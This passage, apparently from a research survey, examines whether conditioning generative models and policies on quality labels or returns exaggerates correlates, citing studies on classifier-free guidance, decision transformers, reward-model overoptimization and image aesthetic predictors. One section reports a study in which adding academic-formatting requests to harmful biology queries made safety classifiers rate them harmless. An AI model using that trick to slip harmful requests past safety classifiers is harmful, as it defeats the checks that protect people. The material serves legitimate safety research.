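The trade-off looks the same as with a classifier. FID is best with a little guidance and then gets worse (Ho and Salimans describe it as decreasing with guidance strength, but their tables show it rising after $\gamma = 1.1$ or 1.3). The Inception score keeps rising as guidance gets stronger. Their data establish their conclusion that a sampler can improve these scores without classifier gradients. Both scores still depend on a classifier, however, so they don't establish that people would find the images at $\gamma = 5$ better than those at $\gamma = 2$.

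At $\gamma = 4$ the images had saturated colors, which Ho and Salimans mention only in a caption and did not measure. Strong color is not part of being a malamute, one of the classes they pictured, so the saturation exaggerates something other than the class. Their experiment does not show whether saturation predicts the class labels, as the claim would require, or comes from extrapolating the network's predictions too far.

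If the conditional and unconditional predictions were exact, their difference would be the gradient of an exact classifier. Classifier-free guidance can therefore avoid the classifier's faults only where the learned predictions differ from the exact ones. Ho and Salimans note that the difference between two unconstrained network outputs is not in general the gradient of any classifier. They also warn that a classifier obtained by inverting a generative model can be poor.

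*Generative Models* (2026) reports that switching to classifier-free guidance produces significantly better images. Its explanation is that a classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict the label correctly, whereas a conditional generator has to give high probability to the image's whole structure. Nguyen and colleagues explained fooling images the same way. This explanation holds for errors in the learned gradient, the accidental weights in $a$, but not for correlates that actually distinguish the class in the data, such as water around starfish. A generator has to learn those, and guidance multiplies them along with everything else.

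### Academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness

Text has no pixels to adjust slightly, so attacks on text classifiers usually search over words. Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search against a reward model and found a high-scoring string that a chat model would almost never write, which is the nearest equivalent of a fooling image. An experiment at Anthropic, an AI company, used a correlate that people can read.

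In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used synthetic requests to train classifiers that separate harmful from harmless requests about biology. The classifiers took as input either a language model's raw internal activity or features extracted from that activity by dictionary learning, a method for splitting it into interpretable parts.

Among the second kind, the team found a feature for academic formatting, such as instructions about length and italics, that counted strongly toward "harmless". The feature was active in 10–15% of the requests in three synthetic datasets, and most of those requests were harmless. When the team removed it and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the test sets. The association was therefore real in this data, although academic formatting has nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous.

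They then added each of three endings that asked for academic formatting to 300 harmful requests, making 900 altered requests. Both kinds of classifier had rated the originals as probably harmful, but they rated almost all of the altered requests as harmless. For comparison, the team derived other endings from the raw activity. These were polite thanks, and most requests that ended with them were still rated harmful. The team describes this work as preliminary and gives no exact success rates.

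Unlike the pixel pattern, formatting varies a good deal in the data, so conditioning would exaggerate it too. Suppose that half of all requests are harmless, that 12% ask for academic formatting, and that 80% of those are harmless. Conditioning on "harmless" raises the formatted share from 12% to 19%. The attack raises it to 100% while leaving the harmful content unchanged, a combination that was rare in the training data. Conditioning would have removed most of the harmful content, because that content also predicts the label. A shortcut that lets an attack completely defeat a classifier may therefore cause only moderate distortion in a generator conditioned on the same label.

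### The most face-like image

A dispute about faces depends on this same difference between searching and sampling. It began with Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay on the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. One step in that argument, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that human values are fragile, in the sense that leaving out a single component such as boredom could ruin the result. Grace answered that one could call faces fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet systems that learn faces from data do not leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits were blatantly abnormal, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

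Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that he would be impressed when the image that is supposedly *maximally* face-like looks human. Others argued both sides in the online discussion that followed.

Grace's defenders said that Soares had described an operation that face generators do not perform. A generator draws a sample from the distribution of faces and does not maximize anything. Setting its random input to zero produces its most typical face, which is an ordinary portrait. One defender added that Grace's point was that learned models leave nothing important out, and that she had never claimed that classifiers withstand attack.

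Soares's defenders answered that the typical face is the wrong comparison. They argued that someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word. The scorer must then stay accurate under a search for its mistakes, which is much harder than modeling ordinary examples. A critic replied that nobody gets good images from a classifier alone, and that diffusion models get them by combining a classifier's preference with a model of realistic images.

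In response, Soares's side granted that staying close to realistic images prevents nightmarish results, but argued that it does so by trading quality for typicality. Faces lose little quality in this trade because they are common in the training data. The commenter expected that using a classifier to get good faces from a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very fiddly or impossible. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

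The formula for exact conditioning supports the prediction. If $p(x)$ is close to zero for every real face, conditioning on "face" will return other images that the model can generate and the classifier misclassifies as faces, perhaps the fronts of cars. Stronger guidance would push the images toward features that the classifier associates with faces, but the generator has learned nothing about faces that would make those features fit together. The same problem applies to an essay writer who asks for a "12".

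Grace's argument is stronger than Soares's when a conditional generator handles requests its training data covers. Suppose a classifier labels an ordinary image "face" with 99% confidence and a fooling image with 99.99%, but the fooling image is $e^{760}$ times less probable under the base distribution, like the 39-standard-deviation shift above. The tilted distribution would not favor the fooling image until $\gamma$ reached about 76,000. Soares's objection is stronger when the score has no upper limit, as with many learned quality scores, because a large enough error can outweigh any improbability even at $\gamma = 1$. It is also stronger when the sampler overshoots the tilted distribution or the request lies outside the data.

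One of Grace's defenders suggested that a weak classifier guiding a strong generator could produce a perfectly realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. Neither the portraits nor the fooling images illustrate this failure. With a quality label, the equivalent is an essay that reads fluently but argues badly. A person can spot a fooling image at a glance, but to find the flaw in that essay, they have to judge the argument independently.

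## Experiments where true quality can be measured

Judging the arguments of thousands of essays at every requested rating would take many careful readers. Researchers therefore use tasks where a formula, a simulator or a second model can supply the true quality with little effort. They can then test the claim directly by requesting a label, measuring the quality of the output, and plotting measured quality against the requested label.

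On such a plot, quality rises more slowly than a correlate under strength 1, levels off under strength 2 and starts to fall under strength 3. When label and quality share a unit, the diagonal marks where users get exactly the quality they request. Quality can fall below the diagonal even under exact conditioning. With the noisy rating of the Gaussian example, a request for +2 then yields an average quality of +1.2.

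The curve alone does not identify a cause, so an experiment is more useful if it tracks the labeler's score or some correlate as well as true quality.

### A learned labeler and a diffusion model

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, come closest to the essay writer's situation. They start with a large collection of unlabeled examples and a small one with noisy quality labels. They fit a labeler to the small collection, use it to predict a label (a pseudo-label) for every example in the large one, and train a diffusion model on the pseudo-labeled examples. A user then requests a target value $t$.

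Their main theorem assumes that each example consists of $D$ numbers but varies in only $d$ directions, as points on a flat sheet of paper vary in two directions although the room has three. True quality is $q(x) = g(x) - h(x)$, where $g$ depends linearly on the position on the sheet and $h$ is a penalty for leaving it. (The paper writes the penalty with a plus sign, but its bound requires a minus.) Protein design is one of their reasons for the penalty, since a sequence that strays from natural proteins may not be stable. With high probability, the shortfall from the target then obeys

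$$t - \mathbb{E}[q(x)] \;\le\; \underbrace{C\sqrt{\Big(\frac{t^2}{v}+d\Big)\frac{d\log n_2}{n_2}}}_{\text{labeler}} + \underbrace{\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{exact}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[g]\big|}_{\text{generator, on the sheet}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[h]}_{\text{generator, off the sheet}}$$

Here $n_2$ is the number of labeled examples, $v$ reflects how much quality varies in the data, and $C$ is a constant.

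The labeler's part comes from its slightly wrong learned weights, and it shrinks with more labeled examples. With $d = 16$ and $v = 1$, this part grows by about 40% as $t$ goes from 0 to 4, and beyond that it grows roughly in proportion to $t$.

On the sheet, the generator's error is the difference between the distribution it produces and the one that exact conditioning on the pseudo-label would give. If the covariance of the data is known, the bound on this error grows in proportion to $t$ up to about $t = d$, and in proportion to $t^2$ beyond that, where the data barely cover the requested region. The bound is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the number of unlabeled examples, so halving it takes 64 times as many examples.

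The loss off the sheet depends on how far the samples are from it and how strong the penalty is. The bound on that distance also grows with $t$.

The theorem only caps the shortfall, so average quality could eventually decline as the target $t$ rises, but it need not. If the shortfall were exactly $ct^2$, average quality would be $t - ct^2$, which peaks at $t = 1/(2c)$ and then falls. A later extension to neural networks multiplies the errors of both the labeler and the generator by a single distribution-shift coefficient, which depends on the target.

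Yuan and colleagues ran a simulation with $D = 64$ and $d = 16$. They drew positions on the sheet from a standard normal distribution, which gives $g$ a standard deviation of 1. For small targets, average quality rose almost as fast as the target. For larger ones, average quality declined, and individual results became more scattered and fell below the target. The samples' distance from the sheet grew over the same range. The penalty appears to have been five times the squared distance, in which case a distance of 0.45 would cancel one standard deviation of quality.

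The measured rise and fall does not fit strength 3 well. A linear labeler fitted by ridge regression to examples on the sheet gives no weight to directions off it, so leaving the sheet could not have raised a sample's score. The generator more likely lost accuracy at targets it had rarely or never seen. The simulation supports strength 2, and its decline resembles the gibberish essay written for a "12".

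The same team also steered Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on captioned pictures. For the true quality, they took an image classifier and replaced its last layer with random weights that output a single number. The resulting network happened to favor colorful natural scenes over dull or monochrome pictures. They scored the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled pictures, added noise with variance 0.01, and trained a labeler $\mu$ on the noisy scores. During sampling they added the gradient

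$$\frac{t-\mu(x_s)}{\sigma^2}\;\nabla \mu(x_s)$$

to the diffusion model's own. The factor $1/\sigma^2$ plays the part of the guidance strength. The target also affects the strength of the push, because an image that the labeler scores at 1 gets pushed 15 times as hard toward 16 as toward 2. Requesting a higher value and raising the guidance are thus hard to separate in this experiment.

The experiment used five targets from 1 to 16 at each of five guidance levels, with 100 images per combination and the prompt "A nice photo". Higher targets raised the labeler's predicted score and widened the gap between predicted and true scores. That supports strength 1, since the images must have gained more of what raises the predicted score than of what raises the true score. Some of the gap may come from using a labeler trained on CIFAR-10 to score a different kind of image.

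In another set of examples, with the guidance level fixed at 100 and the same starting noise, raising the target from 2 to 10 made the images more vivid but visibly lowered their quality. A user who wanted good pictures would call this strength 3, with color as the correlate. The evidence for the drop in quality is a handful of pictures that the team chose as typical, not a measurement.

### Requesting a return

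Control tasks offer much more data. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is the total reward it collects in one attempt, such as the final score in a game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers control the process that generates their data and can produce millions of attempts at negligible cost. After training a policy on a fixed collection of old attempts, they can request any return from it and measure the return it actually earns.

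The label in these tasks is the return from the environment, so no labeler can mistake polished writing for a good argument. Apart from luck, the label matches the goal. Experiments with return-conditioned policies therefore mostly test how a network responds to requests for returns that are rare in the data or missing from it.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target, so the policy's input always includes the reward still to be collected.

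Rare labels caused no difficulty in one of their tests. In a grid of rooms, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to succeed at a door in the third. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. A decision transformer trained on 10,000 random attempts and conditioned on success succeeded 94.6% of the time, and training only on the successful attempts gave 95.1%. This roughly thirtyfold gain is the kind of improvement Russo's result predicts when the criterion matches the goal.

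When Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range, requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in the game Pong and the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker. These results are evidence against strength 2 within the range of the data. On eight robot datasets, the decision transformer scored 56.1 on average, close to the 56.7 from imitating only the best tenth of the data and well above the 39.5 from imitating all of it. Requesting a high return there seems to work much like filtering the data for high returns.

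Chen and colleagues also requested returns above the best in the data. They report that this worked on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, and conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate. However, the policy scored only 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100, so it had plenty of room to improve on its examples.

### Returns beyond the data

A year later, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that sees only the current state and the average reward per step still needed to reach the target return. They used three collections of attempts by a simulated two-legged walker. On the collection with the most poor attempts, RvS's return followed the target up to about the best return in the data, then dropped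 quickly. On the two better collections, its return stayed high under higher targets. The decision transformer's return stayed level on all three.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover suspected that the decision transformer's performance stayed level because the model could ignore the target return, which it receives as a separate item from the state. To test this, they combined the two into one item so that the the model could no longer skip the return. The modified version's performance depended strongly on the target and degraded quickly when the target went beyond the data, so the original's apparent robustness came partly from ignoring unusual targets.

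They also requested an expert's return on nine datasets. On a collection of mostly weak HalfCheetah attempts, RvS scored −0.4 and the decision transformer scored 34.5, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On another HalfCheetah collection, the scores were 16.2 and 42.5. But RvS outscored the decision transformer on five of the nine datasets, so requesting expert performance does not always make RvS score poorly.

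These declines are weak evidence for or against the claim's mechanism, because the experiments don't identify any feature that the failing policies exaggerated. If a walker falls over when asked for a return higher than any in its training data, the return it gets doesn't show whether it exaggerated what distinguished the best attempts, for instance by leaning too far forward, or just moved incoherently.

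Even a policy that conditions correctly on the requested score can lack the information to achieve it. Suppose two recorded attempts pass through the same halfway point. One earns 1 point before it and none after, and the other earns none before and 1 after. Combining the good halves would earn 2 points, but both attempts are labeled 1, so a request for 2 gives the policy no guidance at the start. If it happens to take the action that earns the early point, the remaining target becomes 1, which the data cover, and the policy earns the second point too.

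*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) tested this situation with two datasets. In the easy one, the most common first moves led to a place from which the data contained a path to the goal. When asked for a return it had never seen, RvS did almost as well as methods designed to combine parts of different attempts. The hard one included a third kind of attempt that made the wrong first move the most common, and RvS failed. In both cases the policy fell back on the most common behavior in the data, so its success on the easy dataset was not a response to the higher requested return.

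*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) proves that the problem can persist with ideal data. For any method that learns from states, actions and future returns, and whose policy depends only on the current state and target return, there is a deterministic task where the policy falls short of the best return by at least ½, even if the data contain every action in every state. The proof constructs two tasks with different rewards that produce identical training data, so no such method can do well on both. An essay model faces a similar limit if each essay has only one overall rating, because the rating does not show which paragraphs account for it.

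*Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) chose each target from the returns that were plausible in the current state. Scores kept improving as the targets became more ambitious over the range tested, which is evidence against strength 2 for rare but attainable requests. Targets set too high can still fall outside the data, according to the paper.

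*Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) gave a four-legged robot's diffusion policy a target outside its training range. The policy still earned more reward than it did without a target, and about as much as a baseline whose training range included the target. But many more runs ended early, which the average reward alone would not have shown. The paper attributes these early endings to the large guidance steps that such a distant target produces.

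More recent tests have mostly found that results differ from what was requested. In 2025, *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* removed the best attempts from two robot datasets, then requested returns both below and above the best that remained. The decision transformer often missed the target where examples were scarce. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a version that takes two requests, one for reward and one for safety cost, a measure of unsafe behavior. With the requested reward fixed at the level of the best attempts, some policies exceeded the requested cost, some were much more cautious than requested, and some did both at different targets. The errors varied by task and by trained model. Because they went in both directions, requesting a high reward did not always make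 the policy less safe than requested.

### When luck earns the label

So far the return has stood for the user's goal. In a game of chance, however, the user wants a policy with a high average return, and the return of a single attempt is only a noisy measurement of that average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that conditioning on high returns in such games can select for gambling.

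For an invented example, suppose a policy chooses once between two actions. The safe action has returns that average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The gamble has returns that average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Both distributions are normal, and the data contain each action equally often. Bayes' rule gives the share of attempts with a return of $t$ that gambled:

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid t) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-t^2/18}}{\tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-t^2/18} + e^{-(t-1)^2/2}}$$

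A policy that has learned this conditional distribution perfectly will gamble with the same probability when a user requests $t$, but the outcome of each gamble will be a new random draw.

| Requested return | Chance of gambling | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.07 |
| 5 | over 99% | 0.00 |

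Average quality peaks at a request of about 1.1 and falls steadily after that. A request for 3 produces lower average quality than no request. Gambling, the correlate, increases as quality drops, so the example meets every condition of strength 3. Quality drops because the error has a wider spread for worse outputs, as in the earlier calculations. Extrapolation does not contribute, because the data contain returns of 4 and 5 and the policy follows Bayes' rule exactly.

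Essay ratings can also contain luck if each essay gets one rating from a randomly assigned rater. A style that every rater finds fairly good would correspond to the safe action, and a style that some raters love and most dislike would correspond to the gamble. The second style could receive most of the top ratings despite its lower average. Requesting a top rating would then produce essays in that style, which a new rater would probably dislike.

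Paster and colleagues give an example with three actions that appear equally often in the data. The first always yields a reward of 1. The second yields 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also has a negative average reward. Two-thirds of the attempts that yielded 1 took the first action and one-third took the second, so a policy that imitates those attempts averages $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5)$, or about −0.17. More data would not help, because the policy has already learned the correct conditional distribution. When they trained a decision transformer on 100,000 steps from this task, its average return was −0.02 even at the best target they could find, compared with 1 for always taking the first action.

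They also prove that, given enough data, a policy trained this way can consistently reach a target if and only if knowing that an attempt reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A high return that depends on luck fails this condition, because it suggests that the environment responded favorably.

Two games gave similar results. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where a player wins by making a 128 tile, the decision transformer won about 60% of the time, and increasing the data from 5% to all of its 5 million frames did not help. A method that estimates each action's average return won 70% of the time, so the data supported better play. The other game was Connect Four against an opponent that neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time, with some training attempts from a player who always used that column. The paper's text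 puts the decision transformer's best average return at 0.2, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, but its table gives 0.8. Both are below the best possible return of 1. (Methods that remove luck from the label do better.)

None of this appeared in the earlier robot and Atari tests, where an action has nearly the same result every time. Success on those benchmarks therefore doesn't establish how conditioning behaves when labels are noisy, as quality ratings are.

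### Designs with a known score

In design problems, which have no sequence of actions, the data pair each design, such as a protein or a robot's body, with its measured score, and the user requests a design with a higher score. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) treats the search for a brighter fluorescent protein as estimating the distribution of protein sequences given the desired property. The method keeps a model of realistic proteins in the calculation because a learned score predictor can be badly wrong far from its training data. In exact conditioning, the factor $p(x)$ provides the same safeguard.

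*Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover, 2023) trains a diffusion model conditioned on the score, with extra weight on high-scoring designs. It then uses classifier-free guidance to aim for scores that can exceed the best in the data, and reports competitive results on Design-Bench, a standard collection of black-box optimization tasks.

Results like these are hard to place on a plot of requested against obtained quality, because comparisons on Design-Bench usually report the best design in a batch. Among 128 designs with normally distributed scores, the best averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a more extreme request lowers the average score from 0 to -1 and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. The average score of the best design then rises from 2.6 to 2.9, even though the typical design is worse. This helps an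 engineer who can test the whole batch, but hurts someone who generates and reads only one essay.

The "true" score in a design benchmark may also be a prediction. Some Design-Bench tasks score new designs by looking up laboratory measurements or running a physics simulator, but others, including protein fluorescence, use a model trained on measurements. That model might also overrate designs that the labeler overrates.

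### Selecting with a proxy for a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the most detailed curves. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers from a language model. Each smaller model then served as the labeler. The experiments used best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning to get answers that the labeler scored highly, and measured the quality of those answers with the gold model.

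Best-of-$n$ has one advantage as a stand-in for conditioning on a high score. Because the base model wrote every answer, any decline in true quality must come from what the labeler selects, not from a generator that fails on an unfamiliar request.

The amount of selection has an exact measure. The KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the base distribution is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and $d$ is its square root. As selection increased, the gold score rose and later fell, closely following

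$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each labeler. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to the base model's quality at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it on new data with $n$ up to 60,000, where its predictions were accurate.

Since $d$ grows slowly with $n$, true quality declines slowly under best-of-$n$ after its peak. Suppose the peak comes at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 draws per answer. Choosing the best of 60,000 would still preserve about two-thirds of the peak improvement, and losing all of it would take about 24 million draws. A user who selects from a few dozen answers would probably never see a decline with such a labeler.

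The labeler's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Some features that the labeler rewards but the gold model does not must therefore have kept growing, although the experiment does not identify them. This experiment is the best measured evidence for strength 3 among optimization experiments. The paper attributes the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because with independent Gaussian noise the gold score would have risen forever. It also mentions other experiments with the same kind of data, in which optimized models wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

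Better labelers delayed the decline in gold scores. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and training on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less decline, but labelers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned hardly anything. Making the answering model larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, improved its answers, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between labeler and gold scores was nearly the same.

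The results also bear on the dispute over whether selection is safer than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach a given result, but the two methods' curves looked similar when the paper compared them at equal labeler scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between labeler and gold scores, then peaked at a higher gold score. In this experiment, filtering finished answers did not preserve quality better at the extreme, as davidad's argument would suggest.

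A footnote proposes the corresponding test for decision transformers, requesting each labeler score and measuring the resulting gold score. Yuan and colleagues' image experiment is close to this test, but uses a randomly chosen judge instead of the gold model.

The gold model and the models trained to imitate it share an architecture and similar pretraining, so they may share mistakes. If they all overrate confident nonsense, the gold score won't reflect the harm as answers fill up with it, and the measured decline will be too small. The paper leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's scores and what people want. A gold model could also score strange answers unreliably and underrate some that people would like, which would exaggerate the decline. Exact simulators avoid this uncertainty, but their tasks are less like writing an essay.

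### Sorting the results

The table sorts the main results by the strength of the claim each supports. A fall in true quality counts as strength 3 only if something that predicts the label grew at the same time.

| Test | True quality as the request became more extreme | Strength supported |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, simulation | Rose with the target, then fell as samples left the data | 2 |
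| Yuan and colleagues, images | Fell further behind the labeler's score | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, targets within the data | Rose with the target on every task | None |
| Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, RvS on weak walker data | Fell beyond the best return in the data | 2 |
| Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, decision transformer | Stayed level beyond the data | 2, because the network could ignore the request |
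| Two-action calculation | Fell as gambling increased | 3 |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Rose, then fell while the labeler's score kept rising | 3 |

Paster and colleagues' trained policies are similar to the two-action calculation. They fell short of the best play, as we would expect if luck were the cause, but the paper reports scores for the best target, not for a series of increasing targets.

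Strength 1 has less direct support than the table might suggest, because hardly any of these experiments measured a named correlate alongside quality. In the image experiment, the labeler's score rose more than the true score, but nobody measured how much of the difference was due to color. In the control tasks, the label is the goal and luck has little effect, so there was little room for a correlate to rise more than quality did.

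Extrapolation clearly worked in one of these studies, on Atari games such as Seaquest, where Chen and colleagues got returns above the best in the data. In the study of the four-legged robot, an out-of-range request worked better than no request but caused more episodes to end early. On the easy dataset for combining attempts, the policy did well by ignoring the target, so that result isn't another success for extrapolation. Elsewhere, when policies were asked for more than the data contained, they leveled off, missed the target or got worse.

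## Observations of image and text models trained with quality labels

Outside such experiments, developers rarely have a formula for true quality, so they select or tag training data using people's ratings or a model that predicts those ratings. They can still examine the labeler on its own, find the features shared by the images or replies it scores highly, and look for those features in the generator's output.

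### A linear predictor of people's ratings

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor estimates how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes large collections of captioned images, built it by fitting a linear model that predicts an image's rating from the numerical description produced by CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). The data included 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 rated photographs from the contest site DPChallenge.

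The team also tried networks with more layers, and some of these networks predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. They kept the linear model because its ranking of LAION's images looked best to them, so the predictor reflects the developers' taste as well as the raters'.

A linear model on CLIP features has the form $s = a \cdot f$ used in the Gaussian case, so requesting a high score should move the output roughly along $\Sigma a$. A linear score also has no peak, so the model can't learn that people like some vividness but not a great deal. The invented labeler had the same flaw, since it kept rewarding polish after the polish had begun to harm the prose.

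Weights of this kind can also be used to steer images directly. Eight months before Schuhmann's account, RiversHaveWings (2021) fitted a separate linear regression to the DPChallenge ratings and reported that it gave a direction in CLIP's space that could increase the "aestheticness" of an output. The examples were variants of *Starry Night*. LAION offered a milder version in a search tool, which adds an aesthetic vector to the user's query before looking for matching images. Like best-of-n selection, the tool can return only images that already exist.

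Schuhmann's team scored 2.37 billion images with English captions and published overlapping subsets of them. The last column of the table gives the earlier bound on exact conditioning, which is one divided by the share of images selected.

| Predicted score | Images | Share of the collection | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 or more | 1.2 billion | 51% | 2 times |
| 5 or more | 600 million | 25% | 4 times |
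| 6 or more | 12 million | 0.5% | 200 times |
| 6.25 or more | 3 million | 0.13% | 790 times |
| 6.5 or more | 625,000 | 0.026% | 3,800 times |

The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on images that scored 5 or more, a selection that could at most quadruple the frequency of any feature. Tuning a model on the subset that scored 6.5 or more could amplify a feature by more than that.

The counts are also relevant to the heavy-tail theorem. Each quarter-point increase in the threshold reduces the number of images by a factor that averages 2.7 between 5 and 6, then rises to about 4 just above 6 and about 4.8 just below 6.5. The factor would stay constant if the tail were exponential and shrink if it followed a power law. The scores therefore have a thin tail over this range, as did those of the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that correlates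 are a more likely source of distortion than rare, enormous errors.

### Which images score highly

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, applied the predictor to 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern art. We can use their counts to work out how exact conditioning on a high score would change the output of a generator that otherwise reproduced these collections.

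| Kind of image | Share of all images | Share at 6 or more | Share at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum: European Paintings | 0.9% | 15% | 20% |
| Museum: The American Wing | 4.9% | 14% | 28% |
| Museum: Asian Art | 12% | 38% | 34% |
| Museum: Photographs | 2.7% | 17% | 8% |
| Museum: Greek and Roman Art | 12% | 0.2% | 0% |
| WikiArt: cityscapes, as a share of cityscapes, portraits and landscapes | 14% | 17% | 31% |

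Raising the threshold increasingly exaggerates some kinds of image, as the claim predicts. Cityscapes barely gain at 6 but double their share at 6.5. Photographs gain a great deal at 6 but lose half of that share at 6.5. Only 177 of the museum's images reach 6.5, so the figures in the last column are rough, but the drop illustrates that the best predictors of a good score need not be the best predictors of a top one. Such a drop could not happen in the Gaussian case, where every feature changes linearly with the score.

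The exaggerated subject can be very narrow. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard score 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Both Cortès and Blanchard are known for Paris street scenes, so they could account for as many as 70% of the top-scoring cityscapes. A generator that learned from those scores might produce rainy boulevards rather than a broad range of city scenes.

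Taylor and colleagues found similar patterns in LAION's own collection. Captions that mention women appear in the 6.5 subset more often than expected by chance, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people appear less often. The 25 most common websites supply about 36% of the images scoring at least 4.5 and about 52% of those scoring at least 6.5. Sites where independent artists and photographers show their work are more prominent in the higher-scoring group.

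Some of these differences may have little to do with culture or subject. Taylor and colleagues note that the predictor seems to favor flat, figurative pictures, which would put sculpture and pottery at a disadvantage. A museum's photograph of a fine Greek vase may also be dull, in which case a low score would be fair for the photograph. Separate ratings of the same images are needed to distinguish bias from sound judgment.

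### Agreement with other judges

Baidu's ERNIE team obtained such an opinion for the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026). Annotators with backgrounds in fine art, design and photography compared 1,000 images in pairs and chose the one they found more pleasing. About half were photographs and about a quarter were illustrations or anime. Each annotator completed a separate tournament, because the team had found that several people working on one tournament produced inconsistent rankings. The team used the results to sort the images into ten tiers, then compared the tiers with the scores of four predictors.

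| Predictor | Correlation with the annotators' tiers |
|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.31 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.47 |
| UniPercept | 0.47 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes | 0.76 |

The comparison favors Baidu's own predictor, ERNIE-Image-Aes, because it learned from annotations the team collected for the purpose, but LAION's low figure is still informative. If we treat the annotators' tiers as true quality and assume a Gaussian distribution, a request that raises the LAION score by three standard deviations raises quality by only 0.9 standard deviations. Any trait whose correlation with the score exceeds 0.31 will rise more than quality, and strength 1 requires only that. With ERNIE-Image-Aes, the same request would raise quality by 2.3 standard deviations, and a trait would need a correlation above 0.76 to rise more than quality.

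The ERNIE team describes the LAION predictor's faults differently than Taylor and colleagues do. In the team's examples, the predictor overrates anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated pictures, while ArtiMuse and UniPercept overrate black-and-white photographs. The two accounts are compatible because museums hold little anime, so an audit of museum images could not find a preference for it. Since $\Sigma a$ depends on the data as well as the labeler, developers can expect a predictor audited on paintings to have different correlates on web images.

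Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* that quality scores shift with style. They tested three other scorers on 1,706 images of anime characters, film characters, scenes, stuffed toys and art styles. LIQE and MANIQA, which were trained on natural images, tended to give anime higher scores, while the third, built to detect flaws in AI-generated images, tended to give anime lower scores. Their scores agreed only weakly, even with the anime characters and art styles left out. None of the three consistently scored real images above generated ones, and MANIQA often gave higher scores to generated images with visible flaws. The researchers dropped all three from their main experiments.

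Asking for "high quality" would therefore exaggerate anime features in a generator conditioned on one of these scores and suppress them in a generator conditioned on another.

### Reward models and the people in a picture

All of these audits score finished images. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, also let the scorers change the images. They used three generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step, and adjusted the noise $\varepsilon$ by gradient ascent on

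$$K(\varepsilon) + \lambda\,R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

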